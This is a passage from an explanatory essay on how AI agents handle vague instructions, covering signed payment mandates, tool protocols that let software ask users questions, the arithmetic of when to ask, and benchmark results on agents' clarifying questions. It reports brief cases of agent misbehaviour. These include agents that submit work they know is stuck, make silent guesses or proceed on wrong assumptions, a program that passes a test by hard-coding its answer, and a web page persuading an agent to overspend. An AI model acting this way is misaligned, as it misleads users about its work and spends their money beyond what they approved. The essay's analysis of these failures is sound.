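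The obvious remedy is to measure whether complaints are solved. Where that isn't possible, Holmström and Milgrom showed that it can be better to weaken the incentive on what can be measured. The instruction "Close at least 40" would still permit the five-minute approach but no longer reward it, and would leave the agent room to use whatever understanding it has of what a complaints desk is for.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because law, reputation and conscience supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" wouldn't be enough either, since the boxes might hold medical equipment that somebody urgently needs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield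 conclude that an AI system must be able to consult the norms people use to fill such gaps.

### What a precise statement is good for

Implied terms work well between people who trust each other or can go to court, but they are a poor basis for letting software spend money. Suppose Ruth tells her agent "don't go mad on price" and it buys a £400 ticket. If she objects, her instruction will not settle the dispute, because the airline never received it and she and the agent's developer could argue for weeks about what it meant.

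Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this problem. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2 is built around the *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised.

If the user will be away when the purchase happens, the agent drafts an "open" mandate, which lists the conditions for the purchase. It must also tell the user how it has interpreted the request. The user reviews the conditions on a trusted screen, which must not use a language model, and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. When the agent later finds something suitable, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates. The merchant checks the items against the user's conditions, and the payment provider checks the amount and the payee. The merchant and the payment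 provider each return a signed receipt.

The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker. Even if the merchant uses a language model for other things, every check must run in deterministic code, meaning software that always gives the same result for the same input.

One example in the documentation authorises an agent to buy a single pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9, from one shop, for up to $200, within one hour. The agent finds them at $199 and the purchase goes through. The check would reject a second pair or a price of $201, even if a web page had persuaded the agent to buy. If somebody disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user approved and what each party saw. An instruction like "Nice trainers, not too expensive" could not support these checks or provide this evidence.

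The check covers only the written conditions. The shop in the example offers 30-day returns, but neither of the user's mandates mentions returns, so the same trainers with no right of return would also pass.

A harder request in the documentation is for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The number and price can be entered in fields, but none of the listed conditions covers "close to the main stage". The agent could list particular tickets as acceptable, if it can identify them before they go on sale. Developers can also add new kinds of condition, but each must come with an algorithm for evaluating it, so somebody would have to decide that "close" means, say, the first ten rows. Ruth's "nothing too early" would have the same problem, because the protocol's date condition governs when the payment happens, not when the plane leaves.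 A merchant who can't tell whether a purchase meets the conditions can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the user back to decide.

The guarantees in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) begin only after the agent has worked out what the user wants, a step the specification explicitly places "outside of the scope". Earlier documentation called the signed conditions an Intent Mandate, while version 0.2 uses the terms open checkout and payment mandates. The new names are more accurate because a signature proves that Ruth approved certain conditions, but not that the conditions captured what she meant.

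Formal documents can contain errors too. The AP2 documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, then gives an example in which the maximum is 100.50. A programmer who copied the example's format into a system that followed the definition might set a limit of about a dollar instead of a hundred. But anyone who reads the documentation can find this contradiction, which is harder to do with a difference between two people's unstated ideas of a mad price.

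Software developers use formal statements in a similar way. In specification-first development, the agent and the developer agree on a written specification before the agent writes the program. Amazon's coding tool Kiro turns a request into requirements of the form "when a certain thing happens, the system shall respond in a certain way". A fixed pattern like this is useful partly because it exposes gaps that people need to discuss, such as a "when" that nobody can complete. The template in GitHub's Spec Kit includes an instruction for the model to mark unclear points as needing clarification instead of guessing. People can also check a written specification against the code, as in the 717,000-line project described earlier.

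A test is a more exact kind of specification, which runs the program on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. Ruth's rule about subtracting returns could become a test in which sales are £1,000, returns are £80 and the total must be £920. Anyone can run it at any time, and the result doesn't depend on who runs it or how confident the agent sounds.

The test doesn't specify how to handle goods sold in September and returned in October. Someone writing it is quite likely to wonder about this, and then Ruth can decide. Until she does, a program can pass the test and still produce a total she would reject. It could even pass by printing 920 regardless of the input. More tests make such tricks harder, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

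### Giving software a way to ask

If people can't write everything down at the start, software can at least ask them for what is missing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, has had a feature for this for some time. In the version that Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes, a tool that lacks information replies to the agent's call with a request for input. The application shows the request to the user, then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) quotes the database company Supabase, which wants its tools to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it and to check before running a query that would delete data.

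The tool asks its questions through a simple form. Each field holds text, a number, yes or no, or a choice from a list, and the tool can suggest a default. MCP excludes more complicated structures to make the form simpler for applications to display. The flight search could therefore ask Ruth for her earliest departure time and suggest 08:00. It could not easily let her answer "eight, or half past seven if it saves me £100". She could type that into a text field, but the search would then have to interpret it, which the form was meant to avoid.

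Ruth can accept the form, decline it, or cancel by closing the window. It makes sense to separate declining from cancelling, because someone who closes a window hasn't necessarily said no. But the form has no option for asking what a question means, as people can in conversation. If the tool asks for a "fare class" and Ruth doesn't know what that is, she will have to ask the agent in the chat, accept the default, or give up.

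Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, puts less into fields. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the states a task can be in, such as working, completed or rejected. One of them, "input required", means the agent can't proceed until the user supplies something. This is an interruption rather than a failure, so the task can resume. The accompanying message can contain ordinary text, a file or structured data. The software only needs to detect that the work has stopped for an answer, so the question can be written in ordinary language. Ordinary language preserves more of what people mean, but a program can't check a free-text answer the way it checks a form.

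### Whether ordinary language solves it

Language models remove some of this difficulty, though not all of it. Shipman and Marshall wrote about systems that made people do the formalising, whereas Ruth can just talk and the model translates. A current model also has much of the background that Winograd and Flores thought computers lacked. It would know what a thirsty person means by water, and it would expect Ruth to want the vase left standing. If it were shown all three flights, it could probably see that the 07:50 was worth mentioning.

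But in the example, nobody showed the model all three. Its understanding of Ruth's sentence could affect the search only through the values it sent, and one of those values, 08:00, excluded the early flight before the model could consider it. So the loss has moved from the form Ruth used to fill in to the call the agent writes for her.

*How Notations Evolve* (Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect this. It compares the histories of notations in fields including music, chemistry, dance and juggling. People working together often invent a notation as they go and agree on its rules later. Conversations with AI systems feel just as informal, but according to Zhang and colleagues they depend on formal structures that already exist. The inventors of a notation also tend not to state their decisions about what counts as meaningful. Whoever designed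 the flight search decided that stops matter and legroom doesn't. Ruth and her agent could start calling something "a Lisbon sort of flight", much as the pairs of students in the card experiment settled on "the ice skater", but even after years of use the search would have no field for the phrase.

Permissions have the same limitation. Ruth told her agent that it could read anything in the finance folder except payroll. The software can enforce this by blocking one file. If somebody has copied the salaries into a budget spreadsheet, the agent can still read them there, although Daniel would have realised that he wasn't supposed to look. With tests, some of the intent is lost when somebody chooses which cases to include.

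The agent now translates the principal's intent for the machine, and the principal may not notice. On a travel website, Ruth would have set the 08:00 limit herself, seen one poor result, and moved the slider. When the agent sets the limit, she sees only the poor result. A good model may well choose better values than she would have, so the loss could be smaller on average but harder to catch. This argument is based on how the tools work, so it doesn't establish how often the difference matters in practice.

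The order in which the agent does things matters a good deal. It could search from 06:00 and up to £400, read all the results, and only then apply Ruth's own words. It would find the three flights and could tell her that there is a direct one at 07:50 for £110, if that isn't too early. A broad search takes very little effort and commits her to nothing, so the agent has little reason to put her vaguer wishes into the search fields.

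Paying differs from searching because a mistake costs money, and if the agent can make exceptions for Ruth, somebody else can talk it into making them. She might reasonably let the agent search using her own words but pay only within a signed limit, such as one ticket to Lisbon for up to £270, and refer anything outside it back to her. Storing her original sentence next to the limit would let her check later whether the agent turned down a £275 flight because it misread her or because the number was wrong.

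## Deciding whether and when to ask

An agent that asks Ruth about every doubt saves her little work, but if it never asks, it will sometimes spend an hour on the wrong report. A *clarifying question* is one the agent puts to the principal to settle something the brief left open. It is worth asking when the value of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out a short calculation for comparing the two.

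### The basic rule

Suppose Ruth forgot to say whether the agent should subtract returns from the quarterly sales figures. The agent estimates an 80% chance that she wants them subtracted, so if it subtracts them without asking, there is a 20% chance that the report will need to be redone, which would take 60 minutes. Asking would take 5 minutes of Ruth's time, including the time she needs to get back to what she was doing.

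Guessing costs 12 minutes on average (20% of 60) and asking costs 5, so the agent should ask. More generally, it should ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of asking. The left-hand side is the *value of information*, or how much the expected result improves if the agent learns a fact before acting. With these costs, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5/60, or about 8%. If a mistake took only 20 minutes to fix, a guess would cost 4 minutes on average and the agent should get on with the work.

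Ronald Howard set out the general method in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He imagined a clairvoyant who would reveal an unknown fact for a fee, and worked out the most a decision-maker should pay. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The range of possible rival bids was only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the rival bid was worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, which would hardly have improved the company's bid. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to ask. An agent that doesn't know which of two chart colours Ruth prefers can just pick one, because she can change it in ten seconds.

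The rule as stated treats everyone's minutes as equal, which they usually aren't. If the agent spends an hour redoing the report by itself, Ruth loses only the time she spends spotting and explaining the mistake, say 15 minutes, and the agent's own time costs almost nothing. A guess then takes 3 minutes of her time on average, which is less than the question would. So the faster and cheaper agents become, the weaker the case for asking questions to prevent mistakes that are easy to see and fix.

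A mistake that Ruth doesn't see can do harm beyond the time it takes to redo a report. For example, a wrong total could lead the board to close the Leeds office. Even if she valued that loss at only ten hours of work, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 0.8%.

The rule's weak point is p, which the agent has to estimate itself. Its confidence may be unreliable, and an agent that has thought of only one reading of the brief will put the chance of another at zero. This may partly explain why agents in the AM-Bench experiment rarely asked about missing permissions.

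### When the answer may be wrong

Ruth may also answer in a hurry and get it wrong. If she picks the wrong option one time in ten, asking takes 5 minutes plus a 10% chance of an hour's rework, or 11 minutes on average. That is barely better than guessing. If she were right only 80% of the time, asking would be pointless, because the agent's own guess is just as good.

If Ruth's answers are 90% reliable, the agent should take more care over an unexpected one. It will hear "don't subtract them" 26% of the time, 18% because Ruth means it and 8% because she slipped. The chance that she didn't mean that answer is therefore 31%, and acting on it would lose about 18 minutes on average. Repeating the answer back to her ("Returns left in, then?") takes a few seconds. Daniel did this when he repeated "Monday's".

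### Looking it up, stating an assumption or showing a draft

Often the agent can find the answer without asking Ruth. Suppose checking last quarter's report takes 2 minutes and settles the matter 70% of the time. If the agent asks her only when the check fails, the average time is 2 minutes plus 30% of the 5 minutes a question takes, or 3.5 minutes. It also asks her less than a third as often. Checking first is worthwhile as long as it takes less time than the question multiplied by the chance that the check makes the question unnecessary. Here, the check takes 2 minutes, which is less than 70% of 5 minutes, or 3.5.

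The agent could also state its assumption and carry on: "I'm subtracting returns. Tell me if you'd rather I didn't." Ruth needs perhaps half a minute to read this. Suppose she catches a wrong assumption early four times in five, so that the agent has to redo 10 minutes of work, and otherwise finds out when the report is finished. The average time lost is then 4.5 minutes, or 7.5 if she catches it early only half the time.

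A third option is a quick one-page draft. If Ruth takes 3 minutes to review it, and a wrong guess wastes 8 minutes of work, the average time lost is 4.6 minutes. A draft may also expose misreadings the agent never suspected and can help Ruth decide things she hadn't thought about.

| What the agent does | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Guesses and says nothing | 12 |
| Asks, and the answer is always right | 5 |
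| Asks, and the answer is right 90% of the time | 11 |
| Looks it up, and guesses if still unsure | 5.6 |
| Looks it up, and asks if still unsure (answer always right) | 3.5 |
| States an assumption that Ruth catches four times in five if wrong | 4.5 |
| States an assumption that Ruth catches half the time if wrong | 7.5 |
| Shows a one-page draft | 4.6 |

These inputs are invented, so a difference of a minute between two rows means little. How the ranking changes with the circumstances matters more. Stating an assumption works only if Ruth reads it in time, and a note in the ninth paragraph of a progress report is little better than saying nothing. Stating an assumption about who should receive an email is useless if the agent sends the email in the same second. The agent's options are then to look up the recipient or ask.

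### When software should interrupt

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied the same reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His system, LookOut, examined the emails a user opened and estimated the chance that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or start filling in the calendar.

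Suppose an unwanted calendar entry wastes 20 seconds of the user's time, a missed chance to help wastes 10, and a question takes 2. To waste the least time on average, the software should do nothing if there is less than a 20% chance that the user wants help, act if the chance is above 90%, and ask in between. If the user is busy and each question takes 5 seconds instead, the software should ask only when the chance is between 50% and 75%. Once a question takes about 7 seconds, the software should never ask.

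LookOut offered its help unprompted, so it could always do nothing. An agent that Ruth has given a job usually can't, but it has the same three options when it notices something outside the brief. If it finds a wrong formula in a spreadsheet it was only supposed to read, it can leave the formula alone, mention it or fix it. It would need to be very confident to fix it, because other reports may depend on the old number.

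Horvitz also considered when to ask. His group measured how long people spend on messages of different lengths, so that LookOut could wait until the user had probably finished reading before offering help.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

A question worth asking at the start may not be worth asking later, because the agent has already done some of the work on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

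VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the value of the answer before work begins, VOI(t) is its value at time t, and C(t) is the share of the work already committed to a guess, from 0 to 1. The answer about returns was worth 12 minutes at the start. Once a quarter of the work depends on the guess, the answer is worth at most 9 minutes. After 58%, it is worth no more than the 5 minutes that the question takes. The true value may be lower still, since the agent may have to undo finished work to use the answer.

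Gulati and colleagues assume that an agent can't undo committed work, which is truer of a sent email than of a spreadsheet edit. They also define C as the share of the actions *so far* that depend on the missing fact. Taken literally, this means that if the first action depended on the fact, the answer would be worthless after that action, even with ninety-nine still to come. The limit makes more sense if C is a share of the whole task, as in the example above.

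They expected answers about the goal to lose their value fastest, because nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal. They expected answers about inputs to stay useful longer, since only some steps use the data and an agent can partly work out which data to use by exploring. To test this, they ran 84 of the underspecified tasks from *LHAW* more than 6,000 times with up to four models. The agent received the full brief in some runs and only the shortened one in others. In the rest, the missing information arrived partway through in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measures how much an answer helps at each point, regardless of whether an agent would have asked for it.

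The table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The percentages at the top show progress as a share of the average number of actions the same model needed with the full brief.

| Missing information | Full brief | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
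| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

Each row covers 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so one more success raises a figure by 3 to 6 percentage points. That probably explains why some answers led to better results than the full brief.

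On MCP-Atlas (first row), an early answer about the goal was almost as good as a full brief, but an answer 30% of the way through the task had lost three quarters of its benefit, and one at 70% had lost all of it. In one task, the agent had to export data in a format suitable for spreadsheets. Without further guidance, the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of the three had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format. However, these tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so an answer "at 10%" comes at about the first or second action. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the tasks are software repairs, an answer about the goal was still very useful at 70%.

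Gulati and colleagues' figures for MCP-Atlas hardly support their conclusion that answers about inputs remain useful until about halfway through a task. An answer at 30% or 50% raised success from 33% to 36%, which is about one extra combination out of 28, so answers about inputs had lost most of their benefit as early as answers about goals did. The benefit declined more gradually on SWE-Bench Pro. On the third test, TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded less than a third of the time even with a full brief, and the timing of an answer made no clear difference.

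The results in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* don't support the stronger claim in its opening summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all beat no answer, and a constraint that arrived at 90% still raised success from 56% to 68%. The MCP-Atlas results for constraints are inconclusive, because agents succeeded only 12% of the time there even with the full brief. The clearest sign of harm is also on MCP-Atlas, where success fell from 33% to 25% with a late answer about inputs, a difference of about two combinations.

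A late answer can still cause errors. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, they tried to rescale what they had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors. But these results give Ruth little reason to withhold a rule she remembers late.

The best time to ask is usually after a quick look around and just before the first step that depends on the answer. Waiting until then loses nothing, because the earlier work doesn't need the answer, and the agent may find it without asking. In one task, the brief mentioned "the customer database" without saying which table held the customers. Agents generally found the table by looking through the database, so asking at the start would have wasted the user's time. For Ruth's report, the agent can open the file, list the regions and check last quarter's version before it asks about returns,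 but it should ask before calculating any totals. A question about the goal can rarely wait long, because so much of the work depends on it.

When models could choose when to ask questions in TheAgentCompany tasks, they tended to ask late or not at all. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Developers have since released newer models, and timing is only one part of how well an agent asks.

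### What an interruption costs

The 5 minutes in Ruth's example have to cover the interruption as well as typing a reply, and the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey interrupted people at different points in computer tasks and found that an interruption at a natural break between steps caused less annoyance and frustration than one in the middle of a step.

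Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke found a less expected effect in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008). They had people answer a set of office emails, and interrupted some of them by phone or instant message. Leaving out the time spent on the interruptions themselves, the interrupted group finished sooner than the others and did equally good work. They also reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Interruptions about the job in hand were no easier on them than interruptions about something else. (The popular claim that people need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption does not come from this paper.)

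Both were laboratory studies of short tasks, and neither gives a figure that an agent could use for c. They suggest that counting only lost minutes misses part of the burden of an interruption, because people make up the time by working harder. They also suggest that an agent should hold a question until Ruth finishes what she is doing, if it can tell when she has finished and the work can wait.

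Asking several questions at once takes less of the person's time than asking them separately. Suppose 4 of Ruth's 5 minutes go on switching her attention and only 1 on the answer. Three separate questions take 15 minutes, but three together take 7. Once the agent is going to interrupt her anyway, each extra question takes only 1 more minute, so minor ones become worth including. If there is a 5% chance that the agent has misread which product names to use, and a mistake would take an hour to fix, the answer saves 3 minutes on average. That is enough to justify adding the question to a message the agent is already sending, but not a separate 5-minute interruption.

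Waiting to collect questions also has a drawback, because more of the work comes to depend on the agent's guess. If the answer about returns is worth 12 minutes, and combining that question with a later one saves 4, the agent should wait only until about a third of the work depends on its guess. Some questions also depend on the answers to others. The agent should not ask how to present the Leeds figures before Ruth has decided whether the report will cover Leeds.

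If Ruth is in a meeting for three hours, the delay may matter far more than the five minutes. The agent loses the whole afternoon if it stops and waits, but it may lose no time if it sends its question and works on the parts that don't depend on the answer. It can also prepare for either reply, for example by calculating the totals with and without returns.

### Asking more or assuming more

People who build and use agents disagree about how often agents should ask. Those who want more questions mostly worry about mistakes that nobody notices. Needless questions irritate users, who complain about them, but a wrong assumption may go unnoticed in a finished report for months. Some decisions also belong to the principal, even when the agent can predict them. Even if the agent is 99% sure that Ruth would let it write to the board, she may want to decide that herself. The formula can account for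 this only if it counts the loss of that choice as a separate harm.

The first argument for acting on reasonable assumptions is that people delegate to save their own attention. Twenty questions at 5 minutes each would take Ruth 100 minutes, and she might write the report herself in that time. She also can't answer some questions, such as the one about the forecast, until she has seen a draft. If most of the questions are trivial, she will start to answer without reading them properly, and the earlier arithmetic shows that a few careless answers are enough to make asking no better than guessing.

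The two sides would probably agree that an agent shouldn't ask about chart colours or guess where to send £8,000. They differ over cases where a mistake would be serious but fixable and the agent is fairly sure of itself. In those cases, a lot depends on whether the agent's confidence is accurate. If it believes it is wrong 5% of the time but is really wrong 20% of the time, it will skip the question about returns that it ought to ask.

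In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can waste a great deal of time, so Anthropic wants the model to look for alternatives, such as asking a question while it carries on working, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also wants special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This is close to what the formula implies, since the potential loss is largest just before an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic also prefers the model to raise concerns before starting a task, because a half-finished job can do more harm than either a finished one or none.

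The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that agents should balance considerations such as minimizing irreversible actions and avoiding bad surprises against finishing the task quickly and well.

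OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, emphasises judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. According to KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version says that a model drawing on memories or earlier conversations should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and not treat a single request as a lasting preference. In one example, an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first if a supplier's bank details have changed.

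*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and replaces the person's judgement with its own. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. According to Mowshowitz, the model should also check with users when it expects that they would not endorse their own request on reflection, and cover several readings of an ambiguous request where it can.

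Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This criticism seems to apply to the invoice example. Changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, a payment is hard to recover, and checking takes a few minutes, so the agent would ask at almost any threshold. A harder case would be an invoice 6% higher than usual from a supplier Ruth has used for years.

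Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully do so. On this subject, the two documents differ less than the dispute might suggest. Both companies accept assumptions about details that are easy to change, but want more care before actions that can't be reversed. Neither sets a numerical threshold for how sure a model must be, and it would be hard to choose one that suited everybody.

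Ruth can set the threshold herself, because she knows better than the agent how much harm a mistake would do and how busy she is. She might add this to her brief: "Decide the layout yourself. If you have to assume anything about the figures, say so at the top of the draft. Ask me before you send anything to anyone else. I'm in meetings until two, so save your other questions until then and send them together." The agent then has rough values for L and c and needs to estimate only p.

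## Asking the right question and getting a usable answer

Ruth can tell the agent when to interrupt her, but that doesn't help if the agent doesn't realise it needs to ask. An agent that notices a gap may still ask about the wrong thing, or get a good answer and fail to use it. *Ambig-SWE* (2026), an early method for testing agents on incomplete software tasks, examined these abilities separately. The models had trouble telling complete briefs from incomplete ones. But when they asked about an incomplete brief, they got useful information from the user and performed up to 74% better than without answers.

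Later tests also make this distinction. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which tests agents that look things up, separately scores the share of questions that were the right ones to ask and the share that were both right and led to progress. If an agent asks ten questions, of which seven are right and four of those lead to progress, it scores 70% and 40%. The 30-point gap represents the good answers the agent failed to turn into progress.

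### Three ways to ask about returns

Suppose Ruth's brief didn't mention returns, and the agent finds that they matter for the Leeds office. Over the year, Leeds sales rose from £400,000 to £410,000 before returns were deducted, but fell from £380,000 to £365,000 after.

If the agent asks, "Is there anything else I should know about the figures?", Ruth will probably say no. She can't see what the agent has found, and she is so used to subtracting returns that she may not think to mention it.

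The agent could ask, "I'll subtract returns as usual, OK?" Ruth can answer this in a second, but she will probably say yes whether or not she has thought about it. Asking someone to confirm a guess works well when they would notice a wrong one. Here, "as usual" gives Ruth a reason to agree, and she can't tell from the question that the result for Leeds depends on her answer.

A better question is, "Should regional sales be before or after returns? Leeds is up 2.5% on last year before returns and down 4% after." It gives her both options and shows why the choice matters. She can answer in one word, and she might decide that the board should see both figures.

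A vague question can be useful at the start of a job because it may bring up something the agent could never have guessed, such as a plan to move half the Leeds customers to another office. But most tests of agents give no credit for such a question, because an agent could otherwise get all the hidden information by asking "Anything else?"

### A test with hidden gaps

Agents became much better at asking questions during 2026, at least on tasks they can't finish without asking. In April 2026, the best model scored 24% on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 now leads the leaderboard with 79.67%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33% and Grok 4.7 with 76%.

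The test comes from *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Half of its 300 tasks involve changing real software, and half writing database queries. Human annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each task. Of the resulting 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing facts, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

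A simulated colleague has the missing facts. If the agent asks about one of the gaps, the colleague supplies the fact. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Most of the gaps become apparent only after the work has begun. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking questions, but that at least one model could usually solve when given all the information. Failures on these tasks should therefore come mainly from poor questioning.

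Besides task success, they measure the questions themselves with a score called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, with recall, the share of the gaps it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each hit a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that asked a single question and hit a gap would have perfect precision but 20% recall, and would score 33%. An agent that asked five questions and hit four different gaps would score 80%.

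Ask-F1 penalizes missing a gap and asking a useless question roughly equally. That suits a test in which any unresolved gap makes the task fail, but Ruth would rather answer a useless question or two than risk a wrong payment.

### What the current scores mean

Scale Labs does not label the figures in its ranking, but they appear to be the share of tasks an agent solved in at least one of three attempts. The ranking lists GPT-5.3 Codex at 4.33%, close to its 4% success rate in the April paper and far from its Ask-F1 scores there, which were 19% on database tasks and 36% on software tasks.

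In April, the four models tested solved 64% to 91% of tasks when they had all the information. When they had to ask for it, the best result was 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks. The two GPT models rarely asked and proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing missing information but often didn't act on it. In 45% of what Elfeki and colleagues classed as its alignment failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

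The newer models clearly do better, but the rise from 24% to 80% may exaggerate the improvement. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored the 24%, is now listed at 38%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has gone from about 20% to 35%. Since these are the same models, the test conditions may have changed. The best score is still about twice Claude Opus 4.6's current score.

An agent must resolve every gap to pass a HiL-Bench task, so a score near 80% means the best agents now find most of the gaps and use the answers. The ranking doesn't show how many irrelevant questions they ask, because Scale Labs has not published the new leaders' Ask-F1 scores with it.

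An agent that is good at a task won't necessarily ask good questions about it. Claude Opus 5 solves 57% of HiL-Bench tasks but scores 99.4% on a test of fully specified software tasks, according to Scale Labs' overview page. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the harnesses differ and half of HiL-Bench is database work.

The harness also affects how much a model asks. HiL-Bench's instructions tell agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't work out. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran some of the HiL-Bench tasks in May with commercial coding agents in their ordinary settings. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7%, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved 3%. Both had a built-in way to ask the user but seldom used it. Some harnesses had built-in instructions that discouraged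 or prevented questions once the agent had started to write code.

Instructions to ask, combined with a new tool for asking, raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code to only 15%. Codex responded to blunt wording, such as a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask. Claude Code tended to decide it could work out the answer from the existing code, and it improved most when the instructions ruled that out. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agents could ask good questions but didn't know when to. Both models are now several versions old, but someone who wants more questions from a current agent may still have to try more than one instruction.

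### When a guess is good enough to carry on

HiL-Bench is designed so that agents can't succeed by lucky guessing. In everyday work, an agent can usually find a plausible value and continue, so it has fewer signs that information is missing.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a simulated iPhone, a record of 3,051 things its user did in the past, and 130 incomplete requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". For this request, the agent should work out the restaurant from past bookings and ask only about the time and the number of guests, which it can't work out.

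The seven models asked for at most 44% of the details that only the user could supply. Between 60% and 77% of their requests obtained a new detail of this kind, and the rest were unnecessary or repeated. The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required actions, such as making a booking, but got every detail right on only 48% of tasks.

Ning and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing to ask. In a *silent guess*, the agent notices that a detail is unspecified but picks a value without asking. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, often considered asking in its reasoning and then decided against it. In a *silent default*, the agent doesn't notice that there is a decision to make. For example, an agent asked to book a round trip without being given dates kept the ones the app had already filled in. Advice about when to ask could help with silent guesses, but an agent won't apply it to a decision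 it hasn't noticed.

With more of the user's history, agents got more of the inferable details right and asked fewer needless questions, but they were no better at spotting what the history couldn't answer. Obvious obstacles did prompt questions. Agents asked 2.3 times as often as usual when the user's preferred option was unavailable.

Ning and colleagues then told two of the models to look for open points and ask about them before starting. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 were:

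| | Asks when it sees fit | Also checks for gaps first |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with questions per task | 0.24 | 1.37 |
| Necessary details it asked for | 26% | 85% |
| Requests that obtained a new necessary detail | 60% | 43% |
| Details only the user knew that it got right | 42% | 82% |
| Tasks fully correct | 39% | 54% |

The check made a large difference, and the model evidently used most of the answers it got. However, more than half of its requests were now unnecessary. The trade-off is probably worthwhile for a holiday booking, since the user can answer all the requests at once.

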